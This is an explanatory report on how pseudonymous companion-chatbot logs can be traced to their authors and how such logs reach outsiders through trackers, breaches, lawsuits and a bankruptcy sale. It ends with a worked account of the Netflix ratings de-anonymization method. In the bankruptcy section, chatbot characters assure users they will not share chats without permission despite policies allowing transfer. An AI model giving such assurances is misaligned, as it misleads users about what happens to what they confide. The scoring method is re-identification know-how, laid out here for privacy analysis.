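# Re-identifying pseudonymous companion-chatbot logs, and what developers who train on them owe users

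## What a pseudonymous companion chat log contains

A companion chatbot is a chatbot that people use, or that a company designs, for ongoing friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. Two of the best known are Replika, which the company Luka launched in 2017, and Character.AI, where users talk to characters that they or other users have written. People can use such services under a screen name, and the operator may keep what they type. Before it studies the chats, shares them or trains a model on them, the operator can turn them into a pseudonymous log, a record in which names are removed or replaced by a code but each user's messages stay grouped together. Such logs raise the technical questions of whether somebody can trace a log to its author and whether a model trained on it can repeat what the author wrote, as well as the question of what developers owe the people whose chats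 they use.

### An invented log

The log below belongs to a fictional 32-year-old nurse in Port Ellery, an invented city of a million people. The table shows ten of the messages she sent over four and a half months, without the chatbot's replies. The log has been through redaction software, which removes or replaces names, contact details and other direct identifiers. Words in capitals mark what the software took out.

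| Date | Message after redaction | What the redaction left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Hi, I'm NAME. Can't sleep, so I downloaded you. | Very little |
| 3 February | Nights on the renal ward. Four on, four off, since October. | Occupation, ward, shift pattern |
| 11 February | Port Ellery is dead at eight in the morning when I get in. | City |
| 20 February | A year on Sunday since NAME died. I was 31 and choosing my husband's coffin. | Widowhood, date of the death, her age |
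| 9 March | Neurologist says it's MS. Nobody at work knows. | Diagnosis |
| 10 March | Could you send me that breathing exercise? EMAIL | Very little |
| 2 April | My sister gets married on 14 June, up at the lighthouse. I'm doing the speech. | Date and place of the wedding |
| 19 April | She's pregnant. She hasn't even told NAME. | The sister's pregnancy |
| 5 May | Slept with someone from the ward. Felt sick, then fine. | Her sex life, and a colleague's |
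| 15 June | Speech went all right. Photos are up already, I'm the one in green, crying. | A pointer to public photographs |

The software removed three names and an email address. A stricter tool might also remove the city and the dates, but it would be more likely to miss the renal ward or the lighthouse, because neither looks like an identifier. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) found the same gap in real conversations with commercial GPT models, where a search for personal identifiers misses much of the sensitive material, such as detailed sexual preferences or particular drug habits. Identifiers also appeared in 48 per cent of translation tasks and 16 per cent of code-editing tasks, where few people would look for them. Those models were general-purpose assistants, and users of companion chatbots have more reason to confide.

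### From facts to a person

The nurse's log is pseudonymous. It would be anonymous only if nobody could tie it to her, even with outside help. The operator usually needs no help, since it holds the account behind the code. Piispanen, Myllyviita and colleagues reviewed Replika's privacy policy as of 2024 in *Smoke Screens and Scapegoats*. The policy covered messages, photos and voice recordings, as well as the user's name, email address, birth date, work status, payments, IP address and general location.

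Anyone else has to work from the text. The ward, the shifts and the city are quasi-identifiers, facts that don't identify anyone on their own but narrow the field when combined. The author's anonymity set is everyone who fits what is known about her so far. To get from that set to a name, an attacker needs auxiliary data, which is outside information to compare with the log, in this case an obituary, a hospital's staff page or the wedding photographs. Re-identification ties the record to a particular real person. Linking requires only showing that two records or accounts belong to the same person, whether or not anyone learns who that is.

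Just three of the facts about the nurse show how quickly the set of possible matches shrinks. The next table uses invented shares in place of actual head counts in Port Ellery.

| Fact added | Share of the whole city | Set if one multiplies these shares | Share of those still in the set | True size of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in Port Ellery | all | 1,000,000 | all | 1,000,000 |
| Hospital nurse | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
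| Aged 30 to 34 | 8 in 100 | 800 | 15 in 100 | 1,500 |
| Lost a spouse last year | 1 in 200 | 4 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 |

Multiplying the city-wide shares gives four people. That shortcut is valid only if the facts are independent, so that knowing one tells you nothing about the next, and these are not. A city's population includes children and pensioners, whereas its nurses are all of working age, so the age band removes fewer of them than the city-wide share suggests. Widowhood errs the other way, and by more: most people who lose a spouse are old, and among nurses in their early thirties the event is far rarer than in the city at large. The correct calculation takes each share among the people who remain:

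N × P(nurse) × P(aged 30–34, given nurse) × P(widowed, given nurse and aged 30–34)

where N is the city's population and P stands for a share. It leaves the nurse alone in her set.

Treating facts as independent can also make a person look more identifiable than she is. Suppose that one resident in twenty works nights. Applying that share to the 10,000 nurses would leave 500 people. But if half of all nurses work nights, the true figure is 5,000, because night work is much more common among nurses than among residents overall. A claim that a few facts single out one person in a million is therefore doubtful until whoever makes it has counted how often those facts occur together in real data. Even when an estimate comes down to one person, an attacker who knows only published averages cannot be sure that nobody else fits, and still has to find the obituary to learn her name.

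Attackers sometimes guess wrong, so their success is measured by precision, the share of their guesses that are correct, and recall, the share of people with a public trace to match whom they correctly identify. If 400 of 1,000 logs belong to such people, an attacker who puts a name to 100 logs and gets 90 right has a precision of 90 per cent and a recall of 22.5 per cent. Despite the low recall, this attack seriously harms the 90 people identified. An attacker with low precision also causes harm by attributing users' diagnoses to the wrong people.

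### What people tell a companion

Studies of Replika users suggest that little in the nurse's log is unusual. For *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions*, Ta-Johnson (2022) surveyed users in 2019, recruiting them through sites such as Facebook and Reddit, and sorted 59 answers to a question about their usual topics. Thirty-six per cent mentioned events in their lives, major or trivial, 20 per cent their emotions, 17 per cent sex or intimacy, 12 per cent love and 8 per cent work. Seven per cent mentioned other people, including their families and Elon Musk. These shares probably understate how many users' logs contain each topic, because people wrote short lists and a further 36 per cent gave only a broad answer, such as one 25-year-old woman's "Everything, to be honest".

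For *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues coded 111 posts and 4,401 comments collected in May 2024 from the main Replika forum on Reddit. Users described telling the chatbot about their days, their mental health and, in erotic role-play, their sexual preferences. Some held back about their sexual preferences because they feared the law might change. Privacy itself seldom came up, with 29 uses of that code compared with 223 for explicit content. A fan forum over-represents attached and talkative users, so these findings don't show how common such disclosures are among users in general. The researchers hid usernames and scrambled the wording of every quotation to keep the posters from being traced.

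The best evidence on the chats themselves comes from Character.AI. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 adult users in the United States, 237 of whom donated their chat histories. These contained 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages, or nearly 2,000 messages per donor. Language models classified 80.3 per cent of sessions as involving emotional and social support, which included health worries, and 68.0 per cent as involving romantic or intimate role-play. Among conversations with a high level of disclosure, 60.8 per cent touched on emotional distress, 18.0 per cent on suicidal thoughts and 17.5 per cent on substance use. Only 11.8 per cent of those surveyed gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, yet 92.9 per cent of donors had at least one companionship conversation. Donors may well have less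 to hide than users who declined to share their chats, so the figures may understate how much sensitive material such logs contain.

Role-play gives the user some cover, because a divorce mentioned in a log may belong to a character. Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, interviewed 17 people who had had AI partners. One of them talked about his real life with only one partner and played invented characters with the others. An attacker who treats every statement as true would narrow the search with false facts and might exclude the right person at the first step.

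### How these logs differ from search logs

Search logs, such as those AOL released in 2006, also reveal illnesses and home towns. But companion chatbots ask users questions, which search engines mostly don't. For *I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other* (2022), researchers coded 60 conversations from an experiment in which people chatted seven times over three weeks with Mitsuku, an older social chatbot. The more questions the chatbot asked, the more its users disclosed. This is a correlation in a small sample, and talkative users may draw more questions, but later accounts are consistent with it. One forum member quoted by Henriksen and colleagues warned that Replikas may ask for "personal information and secrets". A woman interviewed by Ma and colleagues hesitated to send her AI partner a photograph, but sent it after she was assured that the AI would not store it. Chatbots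 can also discourage sharing. Another participant stopped sending pictures of his face because his chatbot objected to them.

Users may reveal more as their relationship with a chatbot develops. *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* (2022) interviewed 25 people over twelve weeks about their relationships with Replika and found that these formed gradually, with wide differences in when people began to confide. All 17 people interviewed by Ma and colleagues said that their limits had loosened as they grew closer to the chatbot. A user who is careful in the first week may therefore be much less careful by the twentieth, and the early messages stay grouped with the late ones. Azam, Karim and Das (2026), in *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion*, found the same shift in 2,909 Reddit posts, whose writers had come to regard their chats as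 something like a diary. One writer deleted an account after finding that the chatbot had saved notes on their social anxiety and the aftermath of a trauma.

A log also contains information about people who never used the app. The nurse's sister has not agreed to let any company store the news of her pregnancy. Ma and colleagues interviewed a woman who had talked to her chatbot about her unhappy marriage, and who hid from her husband the rings she had bought for her wedding to the chatbot. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models protect such information, uses the term interdependent privacy for cases where one person's privacy depends on what others choose to share. Its example is Cambridge Analytica, which collected data on Facebook users through friends who had taken a survey. These other people can also expose the log's author. Even if the nurse posts nothing about herself,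 if her sister puts the wedding online, someone reading the log can use the date and the lighthouse to identify the sister, and through her the nurse.

### Three harms

The most obvious harm is that someone could obtain the log through a leak, a sale or a research release and link it to the nurse. They would then know everything in it about her, including the diagnosis and the night in May. A colleague who already knew one of these facts could use it to recognize her and learn the rest.

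A company can use a sensitive trait to harm a user without knowing her name. For example, it could sort its accounts by likely illness and loneliness, then show account 48213 an ad for a costly supplement at four in the morning. Neither perfect redaction nor an anonymity set of thousands would prevent this as long as the company can still reach the account. The company can also infer a trait that the log never states, and a wrong guess can cause harm too. Some Replika users in the study by Henriksen and colleagues raised this concern when they asked whether their conversations would lead to advertisements.

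The remaining harm is that a model repeats her words. Memorisation means that a model retains specific training text and can reproduce it or reveal that it was trained on it. This may involve no attacker, only another user who receives a sentence about a pregnant bride and a lighthouse. The harm depends on the sentence and the reader. "Felt sick, then fine" identifies nobody, but a guest at the wedding would need only a few words of the April messages to recognise her.

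### From stored chat to training data

A training pipeline is the series of steps that turns stored chats into a trained model: selection, cleaning, labelling, training and release. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the one Meta built for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta logs the conversations, then filters them for safety and for "high-risk identifiers", aiming to keep identifying information out of later steps. A model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. Engineers use the embeddings to discard near-duplicates, which leaves unusual conversations in. They also adjust the mix, for example by capping any one character's share at 3 per cent. Human annotators read conversation histories, rank alternative replies and rewrite poor ones. Meta uses their rankings to train a reward model, which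 scores replies. A chat model writes several candidate replies for each selected conversation, and the highest-scoring one enters the training set with the conversation before it if its score clears a threshold. Meta further trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on these pairs and other data, released the result, logged new conversations and repeated the process, through fifteen versions in all. Annotators could therefore read a message like the nurse's, and a model could be trained on it. The paper does not specify whether the privacy filter treats a shift pattern or a wedding date as a high-risk identifier.

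## How chat logs reach people outside the conversation

To trace the nurse in Port Ellery, someone first has to get her log. Meta's annotators read such chats as part of their job. Logs also leave companies through advertising code, security failures, public links, lawsuits and bankruptcy sales. How hard it is to identify a chat's writer depends on what other data comes with the text. An email address may be enough by itself, while a device number has to be matched against another list. If there is only the text, the searcher has to rely on details in it, such as the ward and the wedding in the nurse's log.

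### Staff and reviewers

On a messaging service such as Signal, the sender's phone encrypts each message and only the recipient's phone can decrypt it, so the company running the service can't read it. With a chatbot, the recipient is normally the company's server, which needs readable text to run the model. Once the company stores that text, only its own rules and access controls keep employees from reading it. A large company can restrict access and record who opens what, but these measures do little in a one-person company, where the developer controls them. In June 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, found that a small developer could read every chat on its service. Such a developer can usually open the account records too.

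Contractors who rate conversations usually see less, but the logs they see are not always pseudonymous. Business Insider reported in August 2025 that contractors working on Meta's AI had seen users' names, phone numbers and email addresses. Redaction software would catch most of these details.

Companies also have people read chats for safety reasons. OpenAI disclosed in the same month that when its systems detect a user planning to harm others, they pass the conversation to human reviewers, who can refer it to the police. A referral is of little use unless it is tied to an account, so a company that makes referrals has to keep chats linked to users. Safety review also directs staff to chats about violence or suicide, which are among those users would least want a stranger to read.

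### Trackers

A tracker is another company's code that an operator puts in its site or app, usually to measure advertising or see where users get stuck. When the nurse opens a page, the tracker sends that company her IP address (the number that identifies her internet connection), an ID stored in her browser, and the address of the page. If the page address or title includes the subject of her chat, the company gets that too. Some trackers record whole sessions for developers to replay, and these recordings can include what she types unless the developer masks it.

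Trackers can also pick up the email address from a sign-up form. They often send it as a hash, a fixed code computed from the address. This gives less protection than it seems to, because the same address always produces the same hash, so a social network can hash its own members' addresses and look for matches. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described this in its 2023 case against BetterHelp, an online therapy service that had uploaded hashed addresses to Facebook, which matched millions of them to its users' accounts.

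Researchers measured this traffic on chatbot platforms in 2026. Thirteen platforms leaked data to third parties, and on eight of them one company received both the conversation and the user's registration email address. Such a company could link many of the chats to named people without reading them. These measurements capture what leaves the user's browser, so they can't show whether the recipient kept, combined or looked at the two pieces of data.

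Counts of trackers are weaker evidence. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, reviewed eleven romantic chatbots in 2024 and reported an average of 2,663 trackers per minute of use. Most of these came from one app, Romantic AI, which had 24,354 in one minute. The average reflects how much advertising code the apps contained, but a tracker that reports only that somebody opened the app does far less harm than one that copies a message.

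### Breaches

In 2024 a hacker broke into Muah.ai, a site where users designed AI girlfriends and other companions, and took a database that held users' email addresses alongside the prompts they had written. Many prompts were sexually explicit, and some described the abuse of children. Have I Been Pwned, a service that lets people check whether their details have leaked, counted 1.9 million addresses. Some people had signed up with an address that contained their full name, so their screen name did not protect them. A search for the address would have identified many others. The database held prompts, not full conversations, but even one sentence describing a sexual fantasy can harm someone when it is linked to their work email.

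In 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews found that the Hong Kong developer of two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had left a server open to anyone who could find it. The server carried about 43 million messages and more than 600,000 images and videos from over 400,000 users. The messages came with IP addresses and device identifiers, but without names or email addresses. An internet provider can match an IP address and a time to a subscriber, but a stranger generally can't make it do so. A device identifier is more useful to a stranger who has another leaked or purchased list that pairs it with a name. Neither method requires analyzing what the user wrote. The photographs are a further risk because a face can identify a user whose text contains nothing specific.

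Chat logs can leak without an intruder. Futurism, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that Character.AI appeared to have shown some users other people's chat histories by accident.

### Public share links

Many chatbots let users turn a conversation into a public web page and share the link. In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT users could also tick a box that allowed search engines to list the page. Fast Company found nearly 4,500 such conversations through Google at the end of July, some about mental health and trauma, and OpenAI withdrew the option within days. By then a researcher had copied close to 100,000 shared chats, according to 404 Media. In August, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok, whose users had not been warned that shared conversations would be searchable.

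The ChatGPT pages didn't display the account holder's name. A reader usually had the text of only one conversation, so they couldn't combine facts that the user had mentioned over months of chats. Some users had typed in their names or pasted their CVs. To identify anyone else, a stranger would have to work from quasi-identifiers.

### The ChatGPT logs in the publishers' lawsuit

A court can make an operator hand over chats even if the operator and its users object. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. Other news publishers brought similar cases, and a federal court in New York is handling them together. The publishers asked for ChatGPT logs to see how often the chatbot reproduced their work. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, but later proposed to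 search the sample itself and hand over only what was relevant. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying information.

OpenAI objected that more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, and that a complete conversation exposes much more than a single question and answer. The publishers replied that OpenAI would remove the identifiers itself, and that a protective order already limited who could see the material and how they could use it. Unrelated chats were also useful to them because OpenAI's fair-use defence depends partly on what people do with ChatGPT in general. Wang declined to reconsider in December. In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order, finding that the limited sample, the de-identification and the protective order sufficiently protected users.

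The sampling may protect users more than the de-identification does. OpenAI had tens of billions of conversations to draw from, so the sample included at most about one in a thousand. Someone with 500 stored chats would have, on average, at most half a conversation in the sample, and the publishers' lawyers would be unlikely to see both a diagnosis the person mentioned in March and a wedding they mentioned in June. Sampling would protect companion-chatbot users less, because a user may talk to the same companion in one unbroken thread for a year. A court that ordered a random sample of such threads would expose each sampled user's entire history with the companion.

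### The Character.AI bankruptcy

When an operator fails, all of its logs can come up for sale at once. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). It had about 12 million monthly users and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Under US Chapter 11, a company can keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts, and Section 363 allows it to sell assets free of most earlier claims.

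The company divided its assets. Disney bid $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, leaving the app, the brand, the AI models, the accounts and the chat histories for another buyer.

Character.AI links each chat to the user's profile and IP address, and possibly to other location data, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), so the chats proposed for sale were not pseudonymous. The buyer would also receive risk scores for users the company had flagged. The sale as first proposed covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. The chats included sexual role-play, and conversations about self-harm and eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists or physicians.

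#### What the company had told its users

Character.AI wrote in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but the policy also allowed it to transfer personal information if the business was sold. The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy ambiguous in an objection filed on 27 October (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The company had last updated the policy on 1 July, when it was already trying to sell its assets. The Trustee wanted it to document what earlier versions had allowed and how it had told users about the changes.

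The chatbots had been less ambiguous. When asked whether it would share a conversation, one replied "Not without your explicit permission", in an exchange that the Trustee quoted to the court. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that a therapist character made a similar promise to testers from two consumer groups. A language model produces such sentences because they suit the character, whether or not anyone at the company has approved them. But a user who has just confided in the character has little reason to check the privacy policy.

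The wording of the policy matters because of a rule Congress passed in 2005, a few years after the bankrupt toy retailer Toysmart tried to sell customer data it had promised never to share. A company that has told customers it won't transfer their personal information can sell that information in bankruptcy only if the sale is consistent with its policy, or after a consumer privacy ombudsman has been appointed and the court has held a hearing. If the sale isn't consistent with the policy, the judge must also find that nobody has shown it would break other laws. Character Technologies argued that its policy already allowed the transfer. The Trustee, 39 states and the District of Columbia asked for an ombudsman.

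At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon did not require a privacy ombudsman but encouraged the company to consider one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Trustee gave notice on 18 November that it had appointed Lucy L. Thomson to the role. An ombudsman advises the court on how a sale would affect customers' privacy and on possible conditions, but cannot stop the sale.

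#### The contract

In October the states had also set out nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its data. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the contract template the company filed on 5 November contained none of them. Nine days later the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. Its backers had registered it in Delaware the day before. Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the company tried to keep the backers' identity confidential, but the judge approved the opening bid on condition that the company reveal it. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

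The signed sale contract of 16 November covers users, mostly to the buyer's advantage. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, Character Technologies made promises about users' consent, age checks and minors, but these expire when the sale closes. The buyer made no privacy commitments for the period after closing. The contract also depends on a court order that allows the chats and account data to move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". The order must also free the buyer from liability for earlier conversations and impose only the obligations the buyer has accepted.

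People who follow the case disagree about whether the old privacy policy would bind the new owner. Sydney Saubestre, an analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley that it would, and that the new owner could change its practices only if users consented. Saubestre thought some users would agree in return for incentives, and wanted the company to ask all users before transferring anything. The attorneys general thought the proposed terms would let the buyer ignore both the policy and requests to delete data. The contract supports their reading of what the buyer wanted, but the outcome depends on the judge's order and on state privacy laws, which the states say still apply in bankruptcy.

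#### The states' objection

By late November the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general of both parties, from 41 states and the District of Columbia. They asked the judge to reject the terms of the sale and to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any deal. They were worried about later owners as well as Smirks and Pangs, which could pass the data to a related company or resell it without telling the users, the states or the court. They also argued that federal law forbids sharing personal information about children under 13 without a parent's verified permission, even if a bankruptcy contract allows it.

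Character.AI has disclosed that it trains on users' interactions, and Jones reports that the states asked the judge to exclude models trained on the sensitive data along with the data itself. The states cited cases in which the FTC made companies destroy models built on improperly obtained information. The request to exclude models goes further than the demand about children's chats, because a buyer could receive a database with every child's account removed and still receive a model trained on what those children wrote.

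#### The winning bid and the company's reply

The auction raised the price considerably. Smirks and Pangs won with a bid of more than $32 million, the company announced on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That is roughly $1.30 for each US account not registered to a minor, and it also covers the app, the brand and the models.

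In the announcement, the company answered its critics by denying that this was "a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said that Smirks and Pangs would continue to run the service, and that the data would move with it so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also said that the buyer would not receive accounts belonging to users under 18 or any data associated with those accounts.

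The first argument is partly right. Many users would be upset to lose a companion they had talked to for years, and a buyer can't preserve that companion without their histories. But that doesn't mean the buyer needs every old chat, the IP addresses and the risk scores, or the freedom to use them for other purposes. The company could, for example, transfer only the histories of users who log in and agree. State attorneys general faced the same argument in 2025, when the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt. They told the court that a buyer's decision to keep the website and the privacy policy did not "magically transform" a sale of customer data into a change of ownership (The Washington Times, 2025), but the judge approved the sale.

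Excluding minors meets one of the states' main demands, but only for users the company knows are minors. If a fifteen-year-old claimed to be twenty and the company's age checks missed it, their chats are still included. Adults' chats about their illnesses and their children are also included, although the states wanted those kept out too.

Judge Shannon is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December 2026. As of 5 December, the chats still belonged to Character Technologies. If he approves them, the company expects to complete the sales around 31 December. If the deal with Smirks and Pangs falls through, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can take its place.

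### Where the identifier comes with the text

A buyer of Character.AI would not need to re-identify most users, because it would receive their profiles with their chats. The same is true of a developer who can open the account database, a tracker company that receives both the chat and the email address, and anyone who downloaded the Muah.ai files. With Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, someone would first have to match a device or an IP address to a person, but would not need the text to do so. The text is the main evidence of who wrote it only in the share links and the court's sample.

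Companies generally remove names from the copies they make for research, training or a court. Hackers and trackers reach the live service, which still has the names, and a buyer acquires the service itself. Redacting the copies doesn't protect users whose chats get out in these ways. Their privacy depends more on what the operator collected at sign-up, which outside code it allowed in the app, and how many old chats it kept. Redaction helps when the recipient has only the copy, and how much it helps depends on what someone can work out from the remaining facts and writing.

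## Matching sparse records: the Netflix ratings

In October 2006, Netflix published the film ratings of 480,189 customers without their names. Two weeks later, Narayanan and Shmatikov, two computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, released the first draft of a method for finding a particular customer's record. The method, described in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (2008), needed only a handful of approximate facts about the person. The records held films, star ratings and dates but no text, so they are simpler than chat logs, and researchers can measure how many facts an attacker needs.

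### What Netflix released

Netflix offered $1 million for predicting customers' ratings 10 per cent more accurately than it did. Under the contest rules (Netflix, 2006), entrants received more than 100 million ratings of nearly 18,000 films. Each rating was from one to five stars and came with its date and the film's title and year of release. Netflix removed everything else about the customers and replaced their account numbers with random ones. It also deleted some ratings, inserted others and changed some dates.

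Each customer's ratings stayed grouped under one random number, so the data were pseudonymous in the same way as the nurse's chat log. On the contest website, Netflix told customers that even if they knew all their own ratings, "you probably couldn't identify them reliably in the data". Its reasons were that it had released only a small sample and had altered it.

Neither altering the ratings nor releasing only a sample gave much protection. Narayanan and Shmatikov asked acquaintances for their rating histories and found two of these people in the data. At most 1 of 306 ratings differed in one record and 5 of 229 in the other. Heavier alteration would have spoiled the contest, and Netflix assured entrants in the rules that its own system predicted ratings about equally well with or without the changes. Sampling about one subscriber in eight lowered the chance that a given person was in the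 data but did not protect those who were included.

### Why a few facts are enough

The attacker knows a few films that the target has rated, roughly how much she liked them and roughly when she rated them, though some of this may be wrong. The attacker wants to find her record and read the rest of it. Earlier work on anonymity assumed that a publisher could decide in advance which columns of a table were quasi-identifiers. Narayanan and Shmatikov dropped that assumption because Netflix couldn't predict which films a customer would mention to a colleague.

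Their attack relies on the data being sparse. Each customer rates a tiny fraction of the available films, and few customers choose the same ones. The researchers measured the similarity of two records by dividing the number of films on which the records agree by the number that appear in either. Even when they compared only the lists of films, without stars or dates, most customers' records had a similarity of 0.5 or less with every other record.

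Suppose that no other record agrees with more than a tenth of the target's ratings. If the attacker knows one rating drawn at random from her record, any other record has at most a one-in-ten chance of agreeing with it. With m such ratings, the expected number of false matches among N records is at most:

N × (1/10)^m

For 480,189 records and eight ratings, that is about 0.005. A dataset ten times as large would require only one more rating to reach the same figure. Multiplying shares gave the wrong answer for Port Ellery because the facts there were related, but it is safe here because the attacker's facts are drawn at random from the record. This holds even if people who like one film tend to like another. A real colleague, however, doesn't remember films at random, and people often talk about popular films, which appear in many records. The method Narayanan and Shmatikov used in practice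 therefore gives those films less weight.

### The score and the test

The attacker compares the known films with every record in the data. Each film that appears in a record adds to that record's score, and a film that doesn't appear adds nothing:

Score = sum of w × (e^(−|difference in stars| / 1.5) + e^(−|difference in days| / 30))

w = 1 / log(number of customers who rated the film)

An exact match on stars or date is worth 1 before weighting. Errors reduce this gradually, so a rating one star off scores 0.51 and a date two weeks off scores 0.63. Narayanan and Shmatikov chose the constants 1.5 and 30 because those values worked best in trials. They print the exponents without minus signs or absolute values, but both are needed, because otherwise a larger error could raise the score.

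Some record will always have the highest score, even if the target isn't in the data. Before guessing, the attacker therefore checks how far the best match stands above the next one:

Eccentricity = (best score − second-best score) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of all the scores, a measure of how widely they spread. If the eccentricity is below 1.5, the attacker makes no guess.

### An example with three records

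Suppose the nurse in Port Ellery had also rated films, and a colleague remembers her mentioning three ratings: five stars for a documentary around 10 March, four for a thriller around 1 April and three for a blockbuster around 20 April. The colleague is wrong about the blockbuster, which the nurse never rated. The films have ratings from 100, 10,000 and 100,000 customers respectively, so with base-10 logarithms their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.2. (Another base would scale every score equally and leave the eccentricity unchanged.)

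| Record | Documentary | Thriller | Blockbuster | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the nurse) | 5 stars, 3 days off: 0.5 × (1 + 0.905) = 0.952 | 3 stars, 15 days off: 0.25 × (0.513 + 0.607) = 0.280 | Not rated: 0 | 1.232 |
| B | Not rated: 0 | Not rated: 0 | 3 stars, 3 days off: 0.2 × (1 + 0.905) = 0.381 | 0.381 |
| C | Not rated: 0 | 3 stars, 60 days off: 0.25 × (0.513 + 0.135) = 0.162 | 4 stars, 30 days off: 0.2 × (0.513 + 0.368) = 0.176 | 0.338 |

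Record A scores 0.851 higher than record B. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation of the three scores, 0.412, gives an eccentricity of 2.07, so the colleague correctly picks A despite having one false fact and two inexact ones.

If the colleague had forgotten the documentary, A's score would fall to 0.280 and B would come first. But B would lead C by only 0.043, with a standard deviation of 0.041, so the eccentricity would be about 1.0 and the colleague would make no guess instead of a wrong one.

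The documentary matters so much mainly because neither of the other records contains it. Its weight is only two and a half times the blockbuster's. A true match can stand out more than this example shows. With three records, the eccentricity can't exceed 2.12, but it can be far higher among hundreds of thousands of records, most of which score close to zero.

### How often the attack worked

To test the method, Narayanan and Shmatikov took ratings from a customer's record, added errors and checked whether the algorithm could find the record again. The table gives their main results on the full Netflix dataset.

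| What the attacker knows | Error in dates | Records found |
|---|---|---|
| 8 ratings, 2 of which may be completely wrong | Up to 14 days | 99% |
| 2 ratings | Up to 3 days | 68% |
| 8 films outside the 500 most rated, 2 of which may be wrong | No dates known | 84% |

Even when two ratings did not identify a single record, they left far fewer candidates. Finding one record among 480,189 takes about 19 bits of information, where each bit halves the number of candidates. With two ratings and their dates, the attacker was about 3 bits short, which is like choosing among eight equally likely records. Other knowledge could then identify the right one. In some tests, knowing how many films the target had rated, to within 50 per cent, more than doubled the chance of finding her record.

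Without dates, the attacker needs to know some of the less popular films the target rated, but 90 per cent of customers had rated at least five films outside the top 500. To test what happens when the target is missing from the data, the researchers deleted her record and ran the algorithm again. With enough known ratings, it usually reported no match.

All these tests drew the attacker's knowledge from the record being matched. They measure how distinctive the records were, but not how often a real colleague or stranger would know enough to find a match.

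For a more realistic test, the researchers used public ratings from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people often post under their real names. They used only a few dozen profiles because IMDb's terms of service restricted automated copying. Two of these profiles matched Netflix records with eccentricities of about 28 and 15, one mainly through the ratings and the other mainly through the dates. For nearly all the others, the eccentricity was no more than 2.

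Matches that strong are very unlikely to be accidental, but nobody confirmed them with the two people. The sample also can't show what share of IMDb users an attacker could find, partly because the researchers didn't know how many of those users were Netflix customers. The method links two accounts, and it reveals the customer's name only if the IMDb profile includes it.

One of the two records included ratings of political, religious and gay-themed films that the person had not posted on IMDb. Narayanan and Shmatikov drew conclusions about his politics, guessed at his religion, and wondered about his weight because he disliked *Super Size Me*. The ratings were real, but such guesses could easily be wrong.

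### What followed for Netflix

Netflix dismissed the research as "absolutely without merit", according to Narayanan and Shmatikov's *An open letter to Netflix* (2010). In August 2009, Netflix announced a second contest, for which it planned to release demographic data as well. The next month, the law professor Paul Ohm warned in Princeton CITP's *Netflix's Impending (But Still Avoidable) Multi-Million Dollar Privacy Blunder* that researchers could use customers' sex, postcode and age to link many of the new records directly to people.

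Staff at the FTC contacted Netflix in October. In December, customers brought a class action over the first release (Proskauer, *Netflix Sued for Largest Voluntary Privacy Breach to Date*, 2009). They sued partly under the Video Privacy Protection Act, a US law that bars video rental companies from disclosing what identifiable customers watch. One plaintiff, a lesbian mother in Ohio, sued as "Jane Doe", Courthouse News reported. Ohm had pointed out that the law allows damages of at least $2,500 per violation, which would come to $1.2 billion for 480,000 customers.

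Netflix settled the lawsuit and cancelled the second contest on 12 March 2010, its chief product officer announced in *Netflix Prize Update* (Hunt 2010). The court therefore never decided whether ratings without names were identifiable. The FTC closed its inquiry the same day without deciding whether Netflix had broken the law. In the closing letter, Mithal (2010), an official in the agency's privacy division, wrote that Netflix had promised to give any future dataset only to researchers who signed a contract limiting its use, to add safeguards against re-identification, and to talk to FTC staff first.

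These promises could not undo the release of the first dataset. The plaintiffs had complained that it was now a permanent public record, and researchers were still sampling it in 2026.

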